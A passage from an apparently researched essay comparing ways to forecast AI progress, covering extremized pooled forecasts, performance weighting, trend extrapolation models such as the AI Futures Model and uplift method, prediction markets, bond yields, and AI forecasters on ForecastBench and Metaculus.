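p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is greater than 1. This multiplies the log odds by a. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why a pooled forecast may need extremizing. Probabilities can't go above 100% or below zero, so random errors in a forecast that should be 99% can lower it a lot but can barely raise it. The mean therefore ends up too close to 50%. Taking the median avoids this problem. Averaging log odds, as Satopää and colleagues (2014) did before extremizing, largely avoids it too.

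Neither solves the other problem, which is that forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. Suppose five people start at 50% and each finds an independent piece of evidence that moves them to 60%. Their average is 60%, but someone who had all five pieces should estimate 88%. If all five had found the same piece of evidence, 60% would be right.

In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, extremizing helped a great deal. Baron and colleagues looked for the value of the extremizing parameter *a* that gave the best Brier score on 80 questions with two possible answers. For people who rated themselves as more expert on a question, the best value for the mean was 2.43, which improved the score from 0.187 to 0.148. For those who rated themselves as less expert, it was 3.08, which improved the score from 0.196 to 0.139, slightly better than the more expert group's.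 These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose *a* using the same questions on which they measured the improvement. In later work they found cases where the best value was below 1, meaning that the pooled forecasts were already too extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives the freedom to choose *a* as a reason for skepticism about extremizing.

The danger is greatest for events with a low pooled forecast. With a = 2, a pooled forecast of 10% becomes 1.2%. If the event happens, the Brier score worsens only from 0.81 to 0.98, because it can't exceed 1. But the odds against the event have lengthened from 9:1 to 81:1, and someone who used the forecast to decide how much to prepare would have prepared far too little. The change improves the expected Brier score only if events with a pooled forecast of 10% happen less than about 5.6% of the time. That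 seems a risky assumption for a sudden speed-up or slowdown in AI, especially when the forecasters have read the same reports.

Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50% may even move it in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that extremizing should, more precisely, move a forecast away from the prior, the probability before anyone considered the specific evidence. If an event's prior is 5% and the pooled forecast is 10%, the evidence has made the event more likely. Doubling the forecast's distance from the prior, measured in log odds, gives 19%, whereas doubling its distance from 50% gives 1.2%. People may disagree about the prior for a break in the trend of AI progress almost as much as about the forecast.

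### Finding enough questions about AI

Performance weights require many resolved questions similar to the one at issue. The Good Judgment Project could collect these quickly because its first-year questions stayed open for an average of 56 days. AGI forecasts don't provide this kind of feedback, so supporters of performance weights have to look for substitutes.

The most direct substitute is a set of short-term questions about AI. In late 2025, LEAP panelists forecast the best score that AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute wants to find the people who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe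 about other topics. This should eventually identify real skill, but after only a few results that beat expectations, the top scorers would mostly be people who expect fast progress in everything.

An analyst can get data sooner with Cooke's seed questions, because the answers can already exist as long as the experts don't know them. For example, the analyst could ask AI forecasters about the results of evaluations that a company or research group has completed but not published. Ten such questions could produce weights within days. They would test whether forecasters know the current state of AI and recognize the limits of their knowledge, which is not quite the same as being able to predict a change. According to Budescu and Chen's summary, Soll and Larrick warn that weighted pools tend to give too much weight to a few people, which can hurt accuracy when the test questions differ from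 the real ones.

Forecasters can also be weighted by their record in a related field. Superforecasters are on the LEAP panel because of such records. Skill seems to transfer better between fields that are closer together. Budescu and Chen found that people's contributions on the forecasting website were positively correlated across all five subject areas they examined, especially among politics, policy and military affairs. In the European survey, only 27% of forecasters improved the crowd's forecasts of both inflation and GDP growth, compared with the up to 23% expected if the two abilities were unrelated. This comparison may understate how well skill transfers, because the survey's forecasters showed little skill at forecasting GDP growth.

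When the record is short, supporters can also shrink the estimated weights toward equality. The simplest version averages the estimated weights with equal ones. The table applies this to the earlier example of two forecasters with nine resolved questions. It shows the error variance of the combined forecast, so lower is better.

| Second forecaster's typical error | Equal weights | Halfway | Estimated weights |
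|---|---|---|---|
| 20% larger than the first's | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Twice the first's | 1.85 | 1.23 | 1.09 |

When the forecasters are similar in skill, weights halfway between equal and estimated avoid the loss from using the estimated weights, and they break even with equal weights after about seven questions instead of 19. When one forecaster is much better, the halfway weights still capture most of the possible gain. Someone who doesn't know how much AI forecasters differ in skill therefore risks little by starting halfway, as long as the forecasters who did better on those nine questions still do better on the next.

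## The case for extrapolating the trend

Weighting forecasters by past performance requires a track record for each one, which hardly anyone in AI has yet. Extrapolation requires only a track record for the method, which can come from other technologies. Researchers can go back decades, extend old trends using only the data available at the time, and measure how wrong the results were. Supporters think a fitted trend with realistic error bars predicts better than opinion wherever a long enough data series exists. Forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend, but supporters think they shouldn't then adjust the result because it feels too early or too late.

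### Error bars from 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) took yearly cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they picked a past year, fitted a trend to the five yearly changes up to that year, and forecast costs for the later years in the data. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave them 8,212 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

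Their basic model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Each year's value is the previous year's plus a steady trend μ and a random shock n. The shocks are permanent. After an unusually good year, the forecast starts from the new, lower cost, whereas an ordinary line fit assumes that the cost will return to the old line. Errors therefore accumulate as the forecast reaches further ahead. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, a trend fitted to m past changes and extended τ years has an expected squared error of

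K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

In the last bracket, τ accounts for future shocks and τ²/m for not knowing the true slope. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well. The table applies the formula to memory chips (DRAM), whose cost fell by about 36% a year with a typical yearly shock of 0.38 in logarithms. The entries are the factors by which a forecast would typically be too high or too low.

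| Years ahead | Trend fitted to 5 yearly changes | Trend fitted to 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 19 | 4.7 |

Uncertainty about the slope becomes the larger source of error when a forecast looks further ahead than the period its data cover (τ > m). Forecasts based only on reasoning models, which date from September 2024, reach that point in early 2029.

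Checking error bars against past forecasts also helps with trend breaks. Several of the 53 technologies had breaks, so the errors Farmer and Lafond measured include the resulting misses. They found that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless, and that their formula described the errors well once they allowed for correlation between shocks in neighboring years.

The sample somewhat favors extrapolation, because the researchers chose technologies whose costs had fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster partway through could not have known. This excluded nuclear power, whose cost rose. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. In DNA sequencing, the fastest, the typical shock was almost as large as the average yearly improvement. METR's time horizons have grown more than twice as fast as sequencing costs fell, so if the same pattern holds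 for AI, the error bars on AI forecasts should be very wide.

Experts have not obviously done better than trend models. Farmer and Lafond say that for decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts with trend models, using past forecasts for energy technologies. The trend models did better overall, though both tended to underestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond would still use expert opinion alongside the trend.

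### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Extrapolation is most convincing when the event being forecast is a point on the graph, as in LEAP's question about an eight-hour time horizon, which METR measures directly. No existing graph measures progress to an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, so forecasters have to decide which measure to extend and what value of it corresponds to the event.

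The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this with effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. It then runs many simulations, with different parameter values, of the growth in computing power, research staff and AI's own contribution to research, and records when each run reaches the required level.

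The original version set that level by extending METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The August 2026 version added two alternatives. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

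Every author gives uplift the most weight in the linear pool that combines the three methods. The AI Futures Project explains that an Automated Coder's uplift is easier to guess than its time horizon or its developer's revenue, and that uplift's growth with effective compute seems closer to exponential than that of time horizons. But uplift is harder to measure than time horizons.

A simplified version of the uplift method has only three parameters. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model extrapolates uplift minus one. If the current uplift is u, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait in months is

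d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. AI's contribution then has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports the same date. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
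| None | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32x | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4x | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x | April 2030 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months, even though the threshold looks like the most speculative of the three numbers. This is an advantage over time horizons. The date depends much more on the current uplift, and the evidence about that is poor. The 4x figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. As a rough lower bound, Kokotajlo took 1.04x, the bottom of the range that METR found in a study of programmers. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

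The growth rate is just as shaky, because it comes from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x. Taken literally, uplift minus one doubled every two months. Correcting for the unusually strong model in the later survey gives a doubling time of three and a half months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to five. The survey results also aren't fully comparable, because the first is a median for heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Farmer and Lafond's formula can't produce error bars from a single change.

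Later evidence has not settled the matter. In October 2026, Anthropic staff reported a 12x uplift in informal polls. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7x speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which seems implausible. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team they would give up to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3x. This figure measures only the improvement over GPT-5.2, so the gap between the two companies' figures is smaller than it looks.

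### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. At the time, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. For a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, Lifland's median was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028. Their medians for the Automated Coder have since changed a lot.

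| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Extrapolation still required judgment beyond the choice of trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model for their two August forecasts, but they chose different parameters and then made their own adjustments. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, while Lifland's was October 2070.

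In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. They used several simple extrapolations. One extended the recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) and gave July or September 2027. Another extended the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation and gave late 2027. An exponential fit to self-reported uplift gave mid-2028.

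They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which is how they read METR's estimate. The median date in those runs was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May.

This filtering depends on METR having correctly identified what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it. Tadepalli suspects that much of it came from extra computing power for experiments, and cites a model in which doubling the growth of that computing power raises the pace of progress 1.24-fold by itself. If Tadepalli is right, the filter keeps runs that overstate AI's contribution and so give dates that are too early.

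The group has also graded its scenario and made another extrapolation from the result. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of progress on each measure with the pace the scenario predicted. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was far behind. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

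The grade depended on the averaging method. Averages across prediction categories gave 58–66%, but across individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The grade for time horizons was complicated by an error in the curve originally published with the scenario, which did not match the group's model. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model.

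By August, the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario reaches an Automated Coder around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive after 28 months, in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. But uplift, the basis of the group's preferred method, was well behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

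*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of these measures, but a simpler extrapolation from the same time was too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisited March 2025 projections of where AI would be by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. AI had passed them by October.

### The shape of the curve

The AI Futures Project thinks that each doubling of the time horizon will probably take less time than the last. It argues that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite. If the doubling time stayed constant, the horizon would always be finite.

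Small differences in the shape of the trend have large effects on the forecast. Suppose the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, the first doubling takes 131 days, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon of one working year | Horizon of three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | Late 2028 | Late 2028 |
| The same time | Early 2030 | Mid-2030 |
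| 10% more time than the last | Mid-2032 | Late 2033 |

In the first row, the doubling times add up to a finite 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029 whatever the threshold. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that the AI Futures Model has the same weakness. Changing only the parameter for how doubling times shrink or grow can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to pin down this parameter.

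Critics raised similar objections to the original *AI 2027* model in 2025. They argued that it formalized its authors' beliefs, so readers who did not already expect an intelligence explosion had little reason to change their minds. The authors reply that the newer model's website lets anyone choose a steady or slowing trend. They also added the uplift method partly to avoid this problem. They expect uplift to speed up too, but the uplift method depends much less on that assumption.

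Kwa responded by building a model with eight parameters instead of 33. It leaves out time horizons and assumes that AI approaches but never reaches full automation of AI research. If AI automates a fraction f of the work, research labor speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), because humans still have to do the rest. Automating 50% doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The median run reaches 99% automation in mid-2032. The dates depend mostly on how quickly further software improvements become harder to find and on how much effective compute each step of automation requires.

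### When the methods agree

In August, Kokotajlo got similar answers from all three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. He called them independent because the parameter guesses came before the calculation, and their agreement made him slightly more confident.

All three methods use the same simulation and the same projections of computing power and research staff, and one person chose the parameters for all of them. If computing power grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will be too early. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing them. Lifland did see the results of the simplified uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

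Forecasts of technology costs show why this kind of agreement can be weak evidence. Moore's law extrapolates costs over time, and Wright's law extrapolates them over cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two across many technologies and finds that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. Averaging three equally accurate methods reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 3% if the correlation between their errors is 0.9.

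For the same reason, the agreement between Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model is weaker evidence than it seems. The parameters in Kwa's model are educated guesses drawn from other timeline models and from asking around. The agreement does show that the broad result holds without most of the AI Futures Model's complications, which answers critics who blame those complications for the early dates.

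Lifland and Halstead allow for mistakes in the model by making their final forecasts less confident than its output. In August, Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, which Halstead lowered to 60% and 80%. Lowering them makes sense if the model is more likely to overestimate the speed of progress than to underestimate it, but the November surprise was that progress was faster than expected.

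### Changing the model or learning from data

The December 2025 model put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than its predecessor had. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the shift to better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, which it said had changed its views more than new evidence had. If correcting a model can move the date by several years, the earlier version's error bars were probably too narrow.

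In its April 2026 revision, the group shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, based on new measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, a judgment that no measurement could have settled. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

One defense of forecasting with a model is that other people can inspect its assumptions and calculate what happens when one changes. Someone who forecasts from intuition also makes mistaken assumptions, but other people can't examine them in this way. Forecasters can also update a model with new data without rethinking the whole forecast. An earlier model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might improve, predicted AGI in 2040. Updated with the faster growth in computing power and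 algorithms that followed, the same model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The group's best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has a better track record than intuition alone. Yet Kokotajlo says he relied almost entirely on intuition for his best-known success, a 2021 essay on what AI would look like by 2026.

The AI Futures Model is harder to test against past data than the technology-cost forecasts. Farmer and Lafond could test their error bars on thousands of past forecasts. Kwa would like to test the simpler model on earlier data too, but doubts that it is possible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. The larger model has the same problem. METR's November report provided one of the first outside checks. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied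 below 4%.

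## The case for following markets and AI forecasters

A market price can change within minutes of important news, because whoever reads the news first can profit by trading on it. A survey taken before the news is out of date, and a model stays wrong until someone revises it. People who would defer to markets see this speed as the best protection against a trend break, since prices can adjust without anyone having to announce the break or decide whom to trust about it.

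Market prices also weight forecasters automatically. Suppose two traders have $100 each. One gives an event a 60% chance and the other 20%, and both bet to maximize the long-run growth of their money. The price settles at 40 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If the event happens, the first trader will have $150 and the second $50, so the first trader's belief will count three times as much in the next price. In effect, the market is a linear pool whose performance weights update after every question.

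That mechanism has a drawback when trends break. If the two traders disagree in the same way about five events in a row and all five happen, the first will have 243 times as much money as the second. People who bet on a trend get rich while it lasts, so they have the most influence on the price when it ends. They may change their minds quickly, and new traders may bring in money, but the weights alone reflect only past results, like any other track record.

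### Prices against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) describes a randomized test of markets against polls. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Some traded in a market that ranked them by earnings. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But the team polls beat the market after the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, then recalibrated the results.

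*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) notes that the market did worse than the polls when the outcome was months away, especially at the start of long questions, and about equally well in the last few weeks. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a market forecast of AGI, which may be decades away.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, collected both kinds of forecast from the same 535 volunteers, whom the tournament had randomly assigned to a market. Before placing an order, each trader had to state how likely they believed the event was. The table shows the results for 113 questions. These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are twice as large as those on the scale used so far.

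| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| Recent beliefs, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Mean of the price and the extremized beliefs | 0.210 |

Nearly half of the improvement in the stated beliefs came from discarding old answers. Much of a market's advantage over a simple poll may therefore be that its prices are recent. A poll can match that if people keep updating their answers, but an occasional survey can't because all its answers become outdated at the same time.

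The difference between the extremized beliefs and the price could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The mean of the two was significantly better than the price alone (p = 0.004) and beat it on 85% of the questions. But the traders could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so this is evidence for adding a poll to a market, not for replacing the market. The traders' pay didn't depend on their profits, and prices might have been more accurate with real money at stake.

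Choosing good forecasters seems to matter more than choosing between a market and a poll. Atanasov and colleagues compared small elite crowds with sub-elite crowds about three times as large. The elite crowds were more accurate in both markets and polls, and the two methods were statistically tied.

Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, on 1,756 daily forecasts of central bank decisions. The superforecasters were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159. The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and daily forecasts of the same meeting are far from independent.

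Quick reactions can also be overreactions. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices moved sharply as traders bet that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. A surprising AI result could cause a similar swing in either direction.

### Thin markets and distant payoffs

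In an ordinary market, every buyer needs a seller. If few people are interested in a question, its price may reflect one person's opinion from last week. An automated market maker avoids this by always offering to trade at a price set by a formula. Under the best-known formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from p to q gains

b · ln(q/p)

if the event happens, and b · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a negative number when q is higher than p, if it doesn't. The sponsor chooses b. With b = $100, moving the price from 20% to 40% earns $69 or loses $29. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most $69.

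In an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found that automated markets were more accurate than ordinary ones, especially on questions with few traders. A sponsor could therefore use automated markets to help with thin trading on AI questions fairly cheaply.

Long waits are harder to fix. If a contract pays a dollar in nine years and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, that dollar is worth 70 cents now. Even someone certain of the outcome should therefore pay no more than 70 cents to bet on it. "No" costs a dollar minus the price of "yes", so if "yes" trades at 20 cents, "no" costs 80, and even someone certain that the event won't happen would do better to invest elsewhere. Likewise, if "yes" trades at 80 cents, someone certain that the event will happen has no reason to buy it. The price of "yes" can therefore stay too high when the event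 is unlikely and too low when it is likely. Traders might still correct such prices if they expected others to change their minds before the contract pays out, and some platforms reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions.

Markets on AGI have a further problem, because the payout may be worth little to the winner. If AI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar hardly matters, and if it kills everyone, nobody can collect. Both possibilities push the price of an AGI contract below the probability traders would give if asked.

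The price also depends on how traders expect the platform to interpret the question. A contract on AGI might trade at 30 cents because traders think AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in time, or because they think it has a 60% chance but that the judge will recognize it only half the time. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains about games with resolution criteria and about how few questions prediction markets cover.

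### What interest rates can say

Bond markets are large, and investors trade 30-year bonds every day. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that these markets already contain a forecast of transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If they save less, borrowers have to pay higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a standard model without uncertainty about growth, the real rate is

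r = ρ + σg + h,

where ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and h is the yearly risk of extinction. With σ = 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by 28 percentage points. Long-term rates were nowhere near that high, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or catastrophic, within about 30 years.

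The inference is less clear if investors think such AI is merely possible. Suppose they think there is a probability p that an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them in 30 years, because they will be either very rich or dead. A 30-year bond then loses a fraction p of its value, which raises its annual yield by −ln(1 − p)/30.

| Probability of such a future | Increase in 30-year real yield |
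|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |

Government deficits and central banks can easily move yields by more than half a point, the gap between the first two rows. Low yields are therefore decent evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI, but they don't show whether investors give it a 5% or a 20% chance. If most investors are ignoring AI, the few who account for it can't easily correct the price, because a bet on higher rates may lose money for years before others agree.

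In 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think that extreme outcomes, whether abundance or extinction, were less likely.

The movement in yields could have other explanations. Yields respond to a release only if it differs from what investors expected, so a mildly disappointing AI model could lower them even if investors remained optimistic about AI. Workers who fear for their jobs may also save more, which would lower rates, but an economic model with one representative consumer leaves this out. The data cover only two years of releases, so other economic news could also account for some of the movement.

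### The rise of AI forecasters

An AI forecaster can answer questions that no market covers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one whether the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 of credits, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because such systems are usually built on the same few language models, and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

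AI forecasters have improved quickly on shorter-term questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws half its questions from data series such as stock prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model in October 2025. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for news on each, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

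The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute has to adjust statistically because the AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own superforecasters work in teams and revise theirs.

The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more recent comparison. It scores two teams head-to-head on a yes-or-no question by taking 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points, which means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, or about 0.3%, and could easily have been chance (p = 0.935).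 Individual humans still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so averaging every available AI forecast would have been a mistake.

Bots also compete directly against humans in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot came third in the spring 2026 contest, and that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20, while the summer contest was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company whose bot came third.

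The most striking evidence is a founder's report to Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If the bot had no edge, its chance of ever reaching that sum would have been at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. So if the account is accurate, luck is a poor explanation, even allowing for many unsuccessful bots that nobody heard about. But the profits may have come from spotting badly priced contracts on obscure subjects, which would be weak evidence that the bot can forecast developments in AI.

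### Forecasting or copying?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on market questions, so a system can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what copying alone would score. The benchmark's index is 100 · (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted Brier score, so always answering 50% gets 50 points.

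| Forecast on market questions | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own runs did barely better than forecasting 50% every time when they weren't given a market price, and when they were given one, they did worse than if they had simply repeated it. Three-quarters of all entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by copying the market price.

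Cassi's system and the superforecasters appear to add something to the market price. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price shown. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the newer price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly better, and each looked better than the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Testing them alone is more defensible because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved questions, and they had seen the prices too.

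Combining the market's forecast with a less accurate one can still reduce error. The formula for the best weights on two forecasts gives some weight to an AI whose typical error is 10% larger than the market's, as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.91. The best mixture would have an error variance 13% lower than the market's if the correlation were 0.6, but only 3% lower if it were 0.8.

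This seems to be true of the AIA Forecaster, built by the investment firm Bridgewater. Flahavan reports in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that it was less accurate than prices in heavily traded markets, but that combining its forecasts with the price beat the price alone. In a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, an AI forecaster only matched the market. According to that forecaster's explanation for one forecast, quoted by Good Judgment, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

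The overlap between market prices and AI forecasts will probably grow. If AI forecasters keep making money, their owners will trade more, and prices will increasingly reflect the AI forecasts. Someone who then averages a market price with an AI forecast may be counting much of the same information twice.

### Their record on AI itself

Most of this evidence comes from politics, economics and sport. ForecastBench also contains many easy questions. On half of its market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Whether AI progress is breaking from its trend is much less settled. AI forecasters rely heavily on historical base rates, which de Neufville considers an enormous advantage, but that advantage is smaller when the past is no longer a good guide.

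In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, according to Alexander. These are famous math problems with million-dollar prizes, and in November AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Events given a 5% chance should still happen one time in twenty, so one miss is weak evidence that the forecasters' methods are flawed. But Alexander reports that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts don't think even this shows a problem with the forecasters' methods.

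Human superforecasters also seem to have underestimated AI forecasters. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* stresses that many superforecasters also said the benchmark's design favored AI. Within five months, the best systems had roughly matched the baseline. According to Alexander, people who simply extrapolated the trend had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027.

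## The case for changing weights and separate scenarios

Markets and performance weights give the most influence to whoever did best under the old trend, and equal weights avoid this only by ignoring track records. A fifth approach allows for the possibility that the best forecaster may change. One version adjusts the weights over time by counting old results less. Another collects separate forecasts for what will happen if the trend breaks and if it holds, then combines them using an explicit probability of a break.

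### Weights that forget

The simplest way to limit the influence of old results is a rolling window, which counts only the latest ones, such as the last 20. Discounting is more gradual, because each result counts for a fixed percentage less than the one after it. At 5% a period, a result loses half its influence in about 13 periods, and at 20%, in about three. Both methods require choosing how quickly old results lose influence, and the best choice depends on when the last break happened, which is often unclear.

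Averaging over windows avoids that choice. The analyst makes one estimate from the latest result alone, another from the latest two, and so on back to the full history, then averages the estimates. With nine quarterly results, the latest gets about 31% of the total weight and the oldest about 1%.

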